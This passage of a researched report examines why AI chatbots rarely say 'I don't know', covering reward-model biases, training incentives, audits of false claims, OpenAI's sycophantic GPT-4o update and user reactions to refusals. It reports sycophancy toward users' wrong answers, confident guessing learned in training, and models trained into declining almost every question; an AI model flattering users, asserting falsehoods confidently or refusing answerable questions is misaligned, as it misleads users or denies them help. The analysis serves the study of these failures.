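matches the raters' choices as closely as possible. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training moves the assistant towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. No person looks at most of these new answers, so if the reward model has a bias, the assistant can learn it.

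Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters choose the more confident of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. A reward model fitted to those choices would score the confident version higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. Training to the optimum would then multiply the odds of the confident version by $e^{0.20/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that initially gave the two versions equally often would end up giving the confident one 88% of the time. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but it shifts the model in the same direction. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found imbalances of this kind in the data behind widely used reward models, and suggests that standard preference training magnifies them.

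Raters are most likely to rely on style when they can't check the content. Someone comparing a precise but false birthday with "I don't know" may have no quick way to check the date, but can easily see which answer is longer, more fluent and more helpful in tone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are tired or struggle to evaluate an answer may fall back on "longer is better", a rule the reward model then learns.

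### The penalty for hedging

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this kind of bias in four preference datasets that developers had used to train an open reward model. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", were also slightly rarer in the chosen texts (2.72% against 2.95%). Raters therefore favoured plain statements over both hedged and emphatic ones. That is enough to encourage hallucination, because a false statement without a hedge is still presented as fact.

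The difference in the datasets is small, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. The reward model trained on them showed a much larger difference. When Zhou and colleagues gave it answers to questions about capital cities, plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. They also compared models before and after preference training. In the GPT-3 family, the pretrained model and the version trained only on example answers hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the preference-trained version expressed certainty more often than it hedged. Llama 2 showed the same reversal, though that comparison doesn't separate the effect of preference training from that of training on example answers.

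In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a tighter test that kept the answer fixed and changed only the hedge. They tested five reward models, including the one Zhou and colleagues had tested and several near the top of a public ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. A sensible judge would rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one. All five reward models instead tended to score wrong answers higher without the hedge. Hedging the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

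*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models also tend to favour responses with a high numerical confidence score attached, whatever their quality.

These biases can change. The oldest of the five reward models favoured long answers, but several newer ones gave long correct answers lower scores, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. Fein and colleagues also reduced the penalty for hedging by removing the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes hedged from direct answers. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. However, they tested only the reward models, so their figures measure the incentives an assistant would face in training but not the effect on its answers.

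### Agreeing with the user

Preference training can also cause sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear rather than what is accurate. Anthropic researchers reported in 2022 that such training made models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. In 2023 they found that human raters and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a truthful one. Rewards based on users' thumbs-up ratings carry the same risk, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in April 2025.

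To test whether reward models favor a user's wrong answer even when they can identify the right one, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. They then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The reward models favored the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. An assistant trained with such a reward model can get a higher reward for confirming a false date than for correcting it, even if the assistant has stored the right one.

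Sycophancy was also harder to remove than the penalty for hedging. The same kind of correction could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Users are often right, so a reward model that ignored their suggestions would lose useful information.

### Why "I don't know" disappears

Checking answers against a key avoids the raters' biases but creates a different problem. Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics, coding and other problems with checkable answers, and the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In one common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model responds to the same question several times. Training then makes responses that score above the average for that group more likely and those that score below it less likely.

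Suppose a model responds eight times to a question it finds hard, with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The table compares the usual reward with one that deducts a point for a wrong answer.

| Response | Number | Right-or-wrong reward | Relative to average | Reward with error penalty | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | +0.875 | 1 | +1.5 |
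| Wrong answer | 5 | 0 | −0.125 | −1 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.5 |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, an abstention can never score above average. If any other response is right, the abstention scores below average and becomes less likely. Wrong answers also become less likely, but guessing overall becomes more likely because the correct guess is strongly reinforced. If no response is right, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With the error penalty, abstaining on this question scores above average, so the model learns to abstain more often.

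Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how much less often four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters declined to answer after reinforcement finetuning. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition problems with a right-or-wrong reward, then gave them questions that have no answer. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or fewer after training.

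In one example, somebody writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The original problem says that the numbers start at 1, which is enough to work out the erased number. Without that detail, the problem has many solutions, but a model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, largely reversed the effect. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on a test of school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on harder competition problems, and did not change on a third test. The smallest model hardly improved until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training problems.

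The same model also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%, although all its training problems were mathematical. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical too, so a model that had learned to decline nearly every factual question would have got the same score. Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge is therefore too strong.

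Training a model on example answers can cause the same problem without any reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the correct answers to a set of factual questions. On four tests without retrieval, its average share of wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, and its accuracy fell from 32.1% to 24.8%. This probably happened because many of the answers were new to the model, so it learned to produce an answer whether or not it knew one.

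### Giving abstention its own value

TruthRL uses the error penalty in the table above, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues compared it with a right-or-wrong reward, which treats abstentions as wrong. With retrieval, and averaged over the four tests, Llama's share of wrong answers was 47.7% under the right-or-wrong reward and 18.8% under TruthRL, a difference of about 29 points. Accuracy was about eight points lower under TruthRL, at 44.4% compared with 52.2%, but still higher than the model's 37.7% before training.

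They also varied the reward for abstaining. If a right answer is given 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $a$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above $(1+a)/2$. The results below are for the test whose training questions they used, again with retrieval.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
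| −1 (same as wrong) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Going from −1 to 0 lowers error by 20 points and accuracy by less than four, so most of the answers it suppresses would have been wrong. Going from 0 to 0.5 lowers accuracy by another six points and error by less than four. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much damage a wrong answer does.

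Rewarding models for declining to answer can also lead them to decline almost every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained models that search for information and gave them a reward of just 0.05 for declining. Starting from scratch, the models ended up declining 99.9% of the time. *KARL* (2026) explains how a model can fall into this "abstention trap". Early in training, most groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions. GRPO divides each response's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, so in these groups even a tiny reward for abstaining has the same effect as a large one. The model stops answering before it has learned which questions it could get right.

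A model can also learn a general habit of answering or abstaining instead of judging each question. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and found a critical size for the error penalty. Below that size, the model kept answering, even on most problems where its earlier success rate was too low to justify an attempt. At four times the critical size, it abstained even on problems it had always solved.

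More recent work suggests that developers can avoid these extremes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar scheme, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, which sets the same 50% threshold as TruthRL. Beam's developers sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and discarded questions on which every response earned the same reward, since the model can't learn from those. For the hardest questions, they also required at least one response to be an abstention. The rate of confident errors fell during training, while accuracy on questions the model could answer stayed about the same.

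Beam's training could discourage useful answers because the judge counts a hedged answer as an abstention. "Probably 3 July" earns half a point whether or not the date is right. This rule prevents the model from getting full credit for a vague guess, but it also doesn't reward the model for making its hedged guesses accurate.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

An alternative is to let the model answer every question but require it to say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is

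$$R = c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, while the same answer with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$E[R] = p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The second term is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, so overstating and understating confidence both lower the score. The remaining term, $p^2$, is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer just because its confidence in that answer is easier to judge. If the reward consisted only of the calibration term, $-(q-c)^2$, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

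Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with the right-or-wrong reward, but the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03 with RLCR, compared with 0.37. On six other tests, RLCR was slightly more accurate (56.2% against 53.9%) and had a smaller calibration gap (0.21 against 0.46), but the model's stated confidence was still far from reliable. A variant for mathematics, first trained to imitate written examples of reasoning about uncertainty, was better calibrated but less accurate on unfamiliar subjects, at 43.8% compared with 52.5% for the right-or-wrong reward.

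With RLCR, someone else must still decide how much confidence is enough to answer. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow a target in the prompt, such as "answer only if at least 80% sure". An earlier attempt had failed, with models behaving almost identically at every target. He and colleagues attribute this to dividing by the spread of rewards, which also creates the abstention trap. If half of a group's responses are wrong and half are abstentions, the division turns their advantages into −1 and +1 whether an error loses one point or nine. This erases the size of the penalty, which encodes the target. He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on.

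Their 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When they told the models to answer everything, accuracy was close to that of models trained the ordinary way. So models have trouble following a stated threshold partly because of how developers train them.

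But 81% is still short of 90%, and the results differed widely between subjects. On competition mathematics, the larger of the two models, with 30 billion parameters, met its targets on average. On a version of SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points. Training had taught the model to adjust to the target, but not to identify which obscure facts it lacked.

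### When training reduces hallucination

Wei and colleagues included ordinary preference training as a comparison and found that it reduced wrong answers when the model had documents to consult but increased them when it didn't. With retrieval, Llama's average share of wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 49.6%, and accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.9%. Without retrieval, wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 57.8%, and accuracy fell from 32.1% to 20.7%. In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrong answers moved in the same directions but by only about a point. This may be because accuracy is easier for a judge to reward when the evidence is provided, but the experiment did not test this.

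Companies also train against these problems. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant advances in reducing hallucinations and sycophancy, and Anthropic has said that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. In a comparison on real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing enabled, OpenAI found that 4.5% of the factual claims made by GPT-5's reasoning model were false, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor, o3. The number of correct claims per response fell only slightly, from 7.7 to 7.2, so the newer model did not lower its error rate by saying very little. The two models differ in many ways besides their rewards, and OpenAI's figures don't show which differences caused the improvement.

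Abstention is more clearly linked to deliberate training. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* describes the small GPT-5 reasoning model as designed to express uncertainty much more often than o4-mini. This fits the large gap between the two models' abstention rates on SimpleQA.

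## Why companies release systems that rarely decline to answer

After training a model, a company chooses which questions its system declines, which model answers by default, how long that model reasons, whether it searches the web and how quickly it responds. These choices affect how often the system answers and how often it is wrong, and each has drawbacks.

| Choice | Cost to the company | Cost to the user |
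|---|---|---|
| Decline more questions | Some users may leave | Loses some answers that would have been right |
| Make a stronger model the default | More computation for every message | Often a longer wait |
| Reason for longer before answering | More computation | A longer wait, or a cap on messages |
| Search the web | More computation and delay | May get false claims copied from unreliable pages |
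| Respond faster | May lose users who need accuracy | More errors on questions that need reasoning or a search |

Companies also vary these settings by price. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from 2026, lists a fast model as the default for all logged-in users, with automatic switching to a reasoning model for harder requests. Subscribers to the cheap Go plan could manually turn on reasoning for up to ten messages every five hours. OpenAI had made a shorter thinking time the default for Plus subscribers who picked the reasoning model, and they could restore the longer one only on the website.

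### Fewer refusals, more false claims

Chatbots began declining fewer questions between 2024 and 2025, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and regularly tests the leading chatbots on false claims from its catalogue of false news stories. In August 2024, the chatbots gave no answer to 31% of prompts and repeated a false claim in response to 18%, according to *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). A year later, they answered every prompt and repeated a false claim 35% of the time.

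Each audit tests about ten false claims, using three kinds of prompt for each. A neutral prompt asks whether the claim is true, a leading prompt assumes that it is, and a malicious prompt tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards, as a propagandist might. NewsGuard defends this mixture in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* by saying that people use chatbots in all three ways. But the combined rate gives malicious prompts as much weight as neutral ones, so it overstates the risk to someone who only asks whether a story is true.

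The claims are also unusually hard, because NewsGuard tests them while they are spreading. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) describes a rumour that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. Two established news outlets had repeated it. NewsGuard asked eleven chatbots about the rumour six days after it first appeared, and six confirmed it, copying an existing error rather than inventing one.

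The table shows the published results. "Debunked" means that the chatbot refuted the claim.

| Audit | Chatbots | False claim repeated | No answer | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | 11 | over 28% | not published | not published |

Between August 2024 and August 2025, non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, false claims rose by 17 and debunkings rose by 14. The chatbots became both more useful and more misleading. If a debunking earns one point, a non-response earns zero and a repeated falsehood loses $L$ points, the 2025 chatbots score higher only when $L$ is below 14/17, or about 0.82. The broader fail rate in NewsGuard (2025), which also counts non-responses as failures, fell from 49% to 35%.

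The doubling of false claims is less certain than the disappearance of non-responses. The rate of false claims rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as over the whole year. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that July's rate was low because there were fewer fast-moving events that month. Each audit contains about 300 responses but covers only about ten claims, so one widely repeated rumour can affect many responses. Scores for single products are even less certain. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* reports that Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17%, a difference of three false answers out of 30.

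NewsGuard calls the change a "structural tradeoff", in which chatbots gained web search, stopped declining questions and began repeating what unreliable sites had published. Axios likewise says the companies let their chatbots respond to more prompts and gave them access to the web. Because both changes happened over the same period, the audits can't separate their effects. Perplexity's result suggests that fewer refusals aren't the whole explanation. The Decoder reports that it debunked every claim in August 2024, so it wasn't refusing any prompts then, yet a year later it repeated almost half of the claims. Claude's rate of repeating false claims stayed at 10%, even though it too answered every prompt in 2025.

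None of the ten companies responded to NewsGuard's request for comment, so their reasons for the change can only be inferred. NewsGuard supplies data for training AI models and building safeguards around them, so its business benefits if chatbots appear to need help judging sources.

The 2026 audits don't show a clear trend. In January, eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That rate was lower than in August 2025 but about the same as in June 2025, and the list of chatbots had changed. NewsGuard ran the audit again in May 2026, but its public summary gives no overall rate.

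### When the alternative is a search engine

A user whose chatbot declines a question may turn to a search engine, so the value of declining depends partly on what the search engine shows. In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR compared chatbots with search engines in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. NewsGuard supplied fact-checks and 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them. NPR and NewsGuard wrote one neutral and one leading question about each narrative, and put all 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

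*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots failed to challenge the false narrative in 12 of 180 responses (7%), while search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages of results (15%). A page of search results failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically, so even on a page that passed, a user could open several links that did so before reaching one that did not. But the standard for chatbots was also lenient. They clearly debunked the narrative only about three quarters of the time, and many of their other answers were muddled. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to a magazine that had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

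The NPR result doesn't show that chatbots have improved since NewsGuard's 2025 audits. NPR used no malicious prompts and tested only the six most popular chatbots, leaving out Perplexity and Inflection's Pi, which had done worst in August 2025. Some of the narratives it tested were also months old, so fact-checkers had had time to respond. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the failed responses still contained useful context and links.

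Even so, the comparison weakens the case for declining every doubtful question about the news. A chatbot that declines may leave users worse off if they turn to search results instead. This concern doesn't apply to AI summaries at the top of search results, because users still have the links when no summary appears. The summaries failed to challenge false narratives more often than the links did, and those on Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk most of the narratives they covered. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries that had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them.

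### The GPT-4o update

Outsiders rarely learn why a company released a particular version of a model. An exception is the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and the decision to launch.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

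Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like the new model in a small A/B test (a trial that compares versions on real people). Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and the release process included no specific test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results, and it launched the model because users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

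OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen that something was wrong and had changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

According to the fuller account, OpenAI tested for hallucination at the time, but used the tests more to track progress than to block a launch. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before its general release. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise about stopping releases, because a blocked launch normally leaves no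 public trace.

The failure concerned flattery, not whether the model admitted ignorance. But if users dislike hearing "I don't know", a model that gives that answer more often would also do worse in user ratings and A/B tests.

### Would users leave?

In a 2025 essay for The Conversation, Wei Xing argued that users would probably abandon ChatGPT quickly if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. Xing called 30% a conservative estimate based on OpenAI's research on hallucination, but that research contains no such estimate for ordinary use. Its 20% figure for birthdays is hypothetical, and many chatbot requests, such as editing a letter, aren't questions about obscure facts. Xing's own evidence comes from an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain measurements than with confident ones.

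An experiment supports the weaker claim that users dislike abstention. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans 18 questions each, with answers that were true, false or a refusal such as "I'm unable to answer that question." Participants were most satisfied with true answers. They preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

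On a five-point scale, an unexplained refusal scored about 1.2. Adding a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised the score to 1.91 when the system refused two of 18 questions. When it refused four, the score rose only to 1.41, which was not a statistically significant increase. Participants also rated the system's other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

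The effect on the whole session was much smaller. Average satisfaction was 3.38 with no refusals and 3.21 with two explained refusals. The experiment understated how useful abstention can be, because its refusals replaced true and false answers equally often, whereas a well-trained model would mostly withhold false ones. But even replacing two false answers, which scored about 3.0, with explained refusals would have lowered the average by roughly 0.12 points. Nobody in the study had to act on a false answer and face the consequences, and people who did might judge refusals differently.

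Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used conversation logs from 15 models to study whether users left after a refusal, which ratings do not show. A chatbot's output is partly random, so the same model may refuse one request and answer an almost identical one. Kireyev compared these cases to estimate how a refusal affected the chance that the user would send another message. Of 13 comparisons with enough data, seven showed a drop of 3 to 17 percentage points, and six showed no distinguishable effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, while the estimate for GPT-4.1-mini was close to zero.

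These refusals followed prompts that showed some sign of risky content, so many were probably about safety rather than missing knowledge. The study also measures only whether a conversation continued, so a user who angrily repeats a refused request counts as staying. Kireyev also cites a 2020 finding that a single failure to make progress preceded about 45% of long-term abandonments of a chatbot. This suggests that some users don't give a chatbot many chances, though the failures may not have caused them to leave.

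So refusals do have drawbacks, but the studies don't show that a product would fail if it declined to answer more often. The experiment tested refusal rates of 11% and 22% on questions the researchers chose, and neither study followed customers who could cancel a subscription.

### What caution costs to run

Xing also argues that a model has to produce several possible responses and estimate its confidence in them before it can admit uncertainty, and that this is too expensive for a free product with millions of queries a day. This is true of some methods, such as the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested, which calls the model three times per question instead of once.

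But training with an error penalty, as in *Honesty over Accuracy*, can teach a model to abstain without generating additional responses, and the developer pays for that training only once.

Longer reasoning costs more per response, and this has affected what OpenAI gives its users. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router that automatically sent harder questions to a slower reasoning model. In December it removed the router for free and Go users, who then got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected reasoning themselves. The router had raised the use of reasoning models among free users from under 1% to 7%, according to WIRED's report *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT's Model Router System for Most Users* (2025).

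Reports give three explanations for why OpenAI removed the router for free and Go users. OpenAI told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat experience, according to The Decoder. An anonymous source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, attributes the change to saving money. All three could be true, since the slower answers cost more and many people didn't want to wait for them. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, which fits the cost explanation but could also mean that paying users are more patient.

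The fast default probably meant more errors for users on hard questions, since models recall stored facts less reliably when they don't reason first. But fast models can improve. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the new default model, introduced in May 2026, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. On difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. These are relative reductions from OpenAI's internal tests, so they don't show how many errors remain. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) notes that better accuracy and new personal touches could also make people rely on ChatGPT more.

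### Competition and the companies' motives

Competition can make caution risky even for a company that would prefer it. If one chatbot says "I don't know" and its rival gives a confident but false answer, the user may switch without discovering the error. If every company became more cautious at once, none would lose users to the others in this way. Companies can also lose users by responding slowly. Chris Clark, chief operating officer of OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, told WIRED that general chatbots compete with Google Search, and that making someone watch "thinking dots for 20 seconds" isn't very engaging.

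This account is plausible but inferred. OpenAI's own statements describe decisions to follow users' ratings and preferences, but not a decision to accept more false answers in exchange for more users.

Some companies have also released models that often decline to answer hard questions, which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that abstention would be commercially fatal. Google's Gemini 4 models rarely guess when they lack an answer on AA-Omniscience, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it declined to answer most SimpleQA questions. Both tests are much harder than everyday use, so ordinary users will see far fewer refusals. A company can therefore train a model to abstain on obscure facts without reaching anything close to Xing's figure of 30% of all queries.

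Xing makes an exception for businesses, arguing that an error in finance, logistics or medical diagnosis can cost far more than the computation needed to avoid it. OpenAI chose medicine, law and finance for its headline figure, which suggests that it expects accuracy in those fields to attract customers. But OpenAI also put the model behind that figure in the free version of ChatGPT, so the line between careful business products and careless consumer ones is less sharp than Xing suggests. A business that wants fewer false answers may also prefer to pay for a model that answers more questions correctly, rather than one that declines more often.

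Businesses that do want a model to abstain more often can't always buy that directly. Kireyev points out that a company building its product on another firm's model through a fixed API can't control how that model was tuned to refuse. Switching suppliers also changes the model's abilities, style, speed and price. The company can add its own consistency check, but it then has to pay for the extra calls and explain the refusals to its customers.

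## How the interface affects whether errors are noticed

Whether a false answer does harm depends on whether somebody notices it. Readers who don't already know the answer have to judge it by its wording and by any explanation, links, statement of confidence or warning shown with it. These help readers pick out errors only if they differ between right and wrong answers. Otherwise, they can make readers more trusting or more suspicious in general, but not better at deciding which answers to doubt.

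### What a single reply leaves out

A page of search results shows several sources, which may disagree, while a chatbot usually gives one reply. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) points out that the AI summaries above Google's search results give a single answer to more than two billion users, who may not realise that AI wrote it. Users who see only one reply also can't tell whether the answer would change if they asked again, which would show that the model was guessing. DeepSeek, for example, gave different answers when asked repeatedly for Adam Kalai's birthday.

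Readers pick up some clues from the wording. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one neutral and one manipulative. Participants readily noticed an overconfident tone, but they often missed flattery and wordiness, which seemed to them like normal chatbot behaviour.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge an answer from its text alone. In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with default explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, which the models got right about half the time.

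Readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, readers' confidence would be higher for the right one only 59–60% of the time, compared with 75–78% for the models' internal confidence and 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that their text did not convey.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The figure for this ability was 54% with long explanations and 57% with replies of about nine words that gave only the answer and a statement of confidence.

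### Explanations make answers more persuasive

An explanation here means the supporting details a model gives for its answer. It does not necessarily describe how the model reached that answer, though many users assume it does.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw a reply from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. The replies came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

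| Theta's reply | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when the answers came without an explanation or link. The study deliberately used questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. Adding explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Adding links increased acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and reduced acceptance of wrong ones by 10, even though most participants never opened a link.

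Adding an explanation to links may still help if the system is accurate enough. Compared with links alone, links with an explanation increased acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. Because there were only two options, anyone who rejected a wrong answer gave the right one. If these rates held for a more accurate system, people would do better with the explanation once the system was right more than about 57% of the time.

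Some explanations contained evidence of the error. In the Brazil example, the wrong answer was "yes", but the explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

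Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared different kinds of explanation. They showed five groups of 25 high-school graduates AI answers to eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants received a bonus for each correct judgement. Those who saw only the solution accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. Adding an explanation that gave reasons for the answer raised these figures to 74% and 58%. With an explanation that gave reasons both for and against it, participants accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones, doing better on both measures than those who saw only the solution.

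The paper's figures contradict its conclusion that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces (the text a model generates while working towards an answer) increase "false trust", defined as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, when participants saw no explanation. It was 43.9% with a one-sided explanation, 41.9% with a reasoning trace and 40.9% with the two-sided explanation. People did accept slightly more wrong answers when shown one-sided explanations, but their acceptance of right answers rose much more. The increase in wrong answers accepted was about four judgements in a hundred, which could easily be chance in groups this small.

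Participants rated the one-sided explanations as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written them after the answer was produced.

### Do cited pages support the claims?

The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment were all real and relevant, and mostly led to accurate information. Early AI search products were often less reliable. In March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked eight AI search tools to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address of news articles. More than 60% of the answers were wrong, according to The Decoder's *Study finds AI search engines struggle with news attribution*. Some tools made up links, and Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports that paid chatbots gave more confidently incorrect answers than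 their free versions.

Xu and colleagues ran a more recent and much larger check of citations in their study of Google's summaries. They split the text into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. The quality of a source was largely unrelated to whether it supported the claim, so a link to a reputable site doesn't show that the site contains the information. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, notes that the 11% figure is subject to limitations in how the researchers retrieved the pages and judged the claims.

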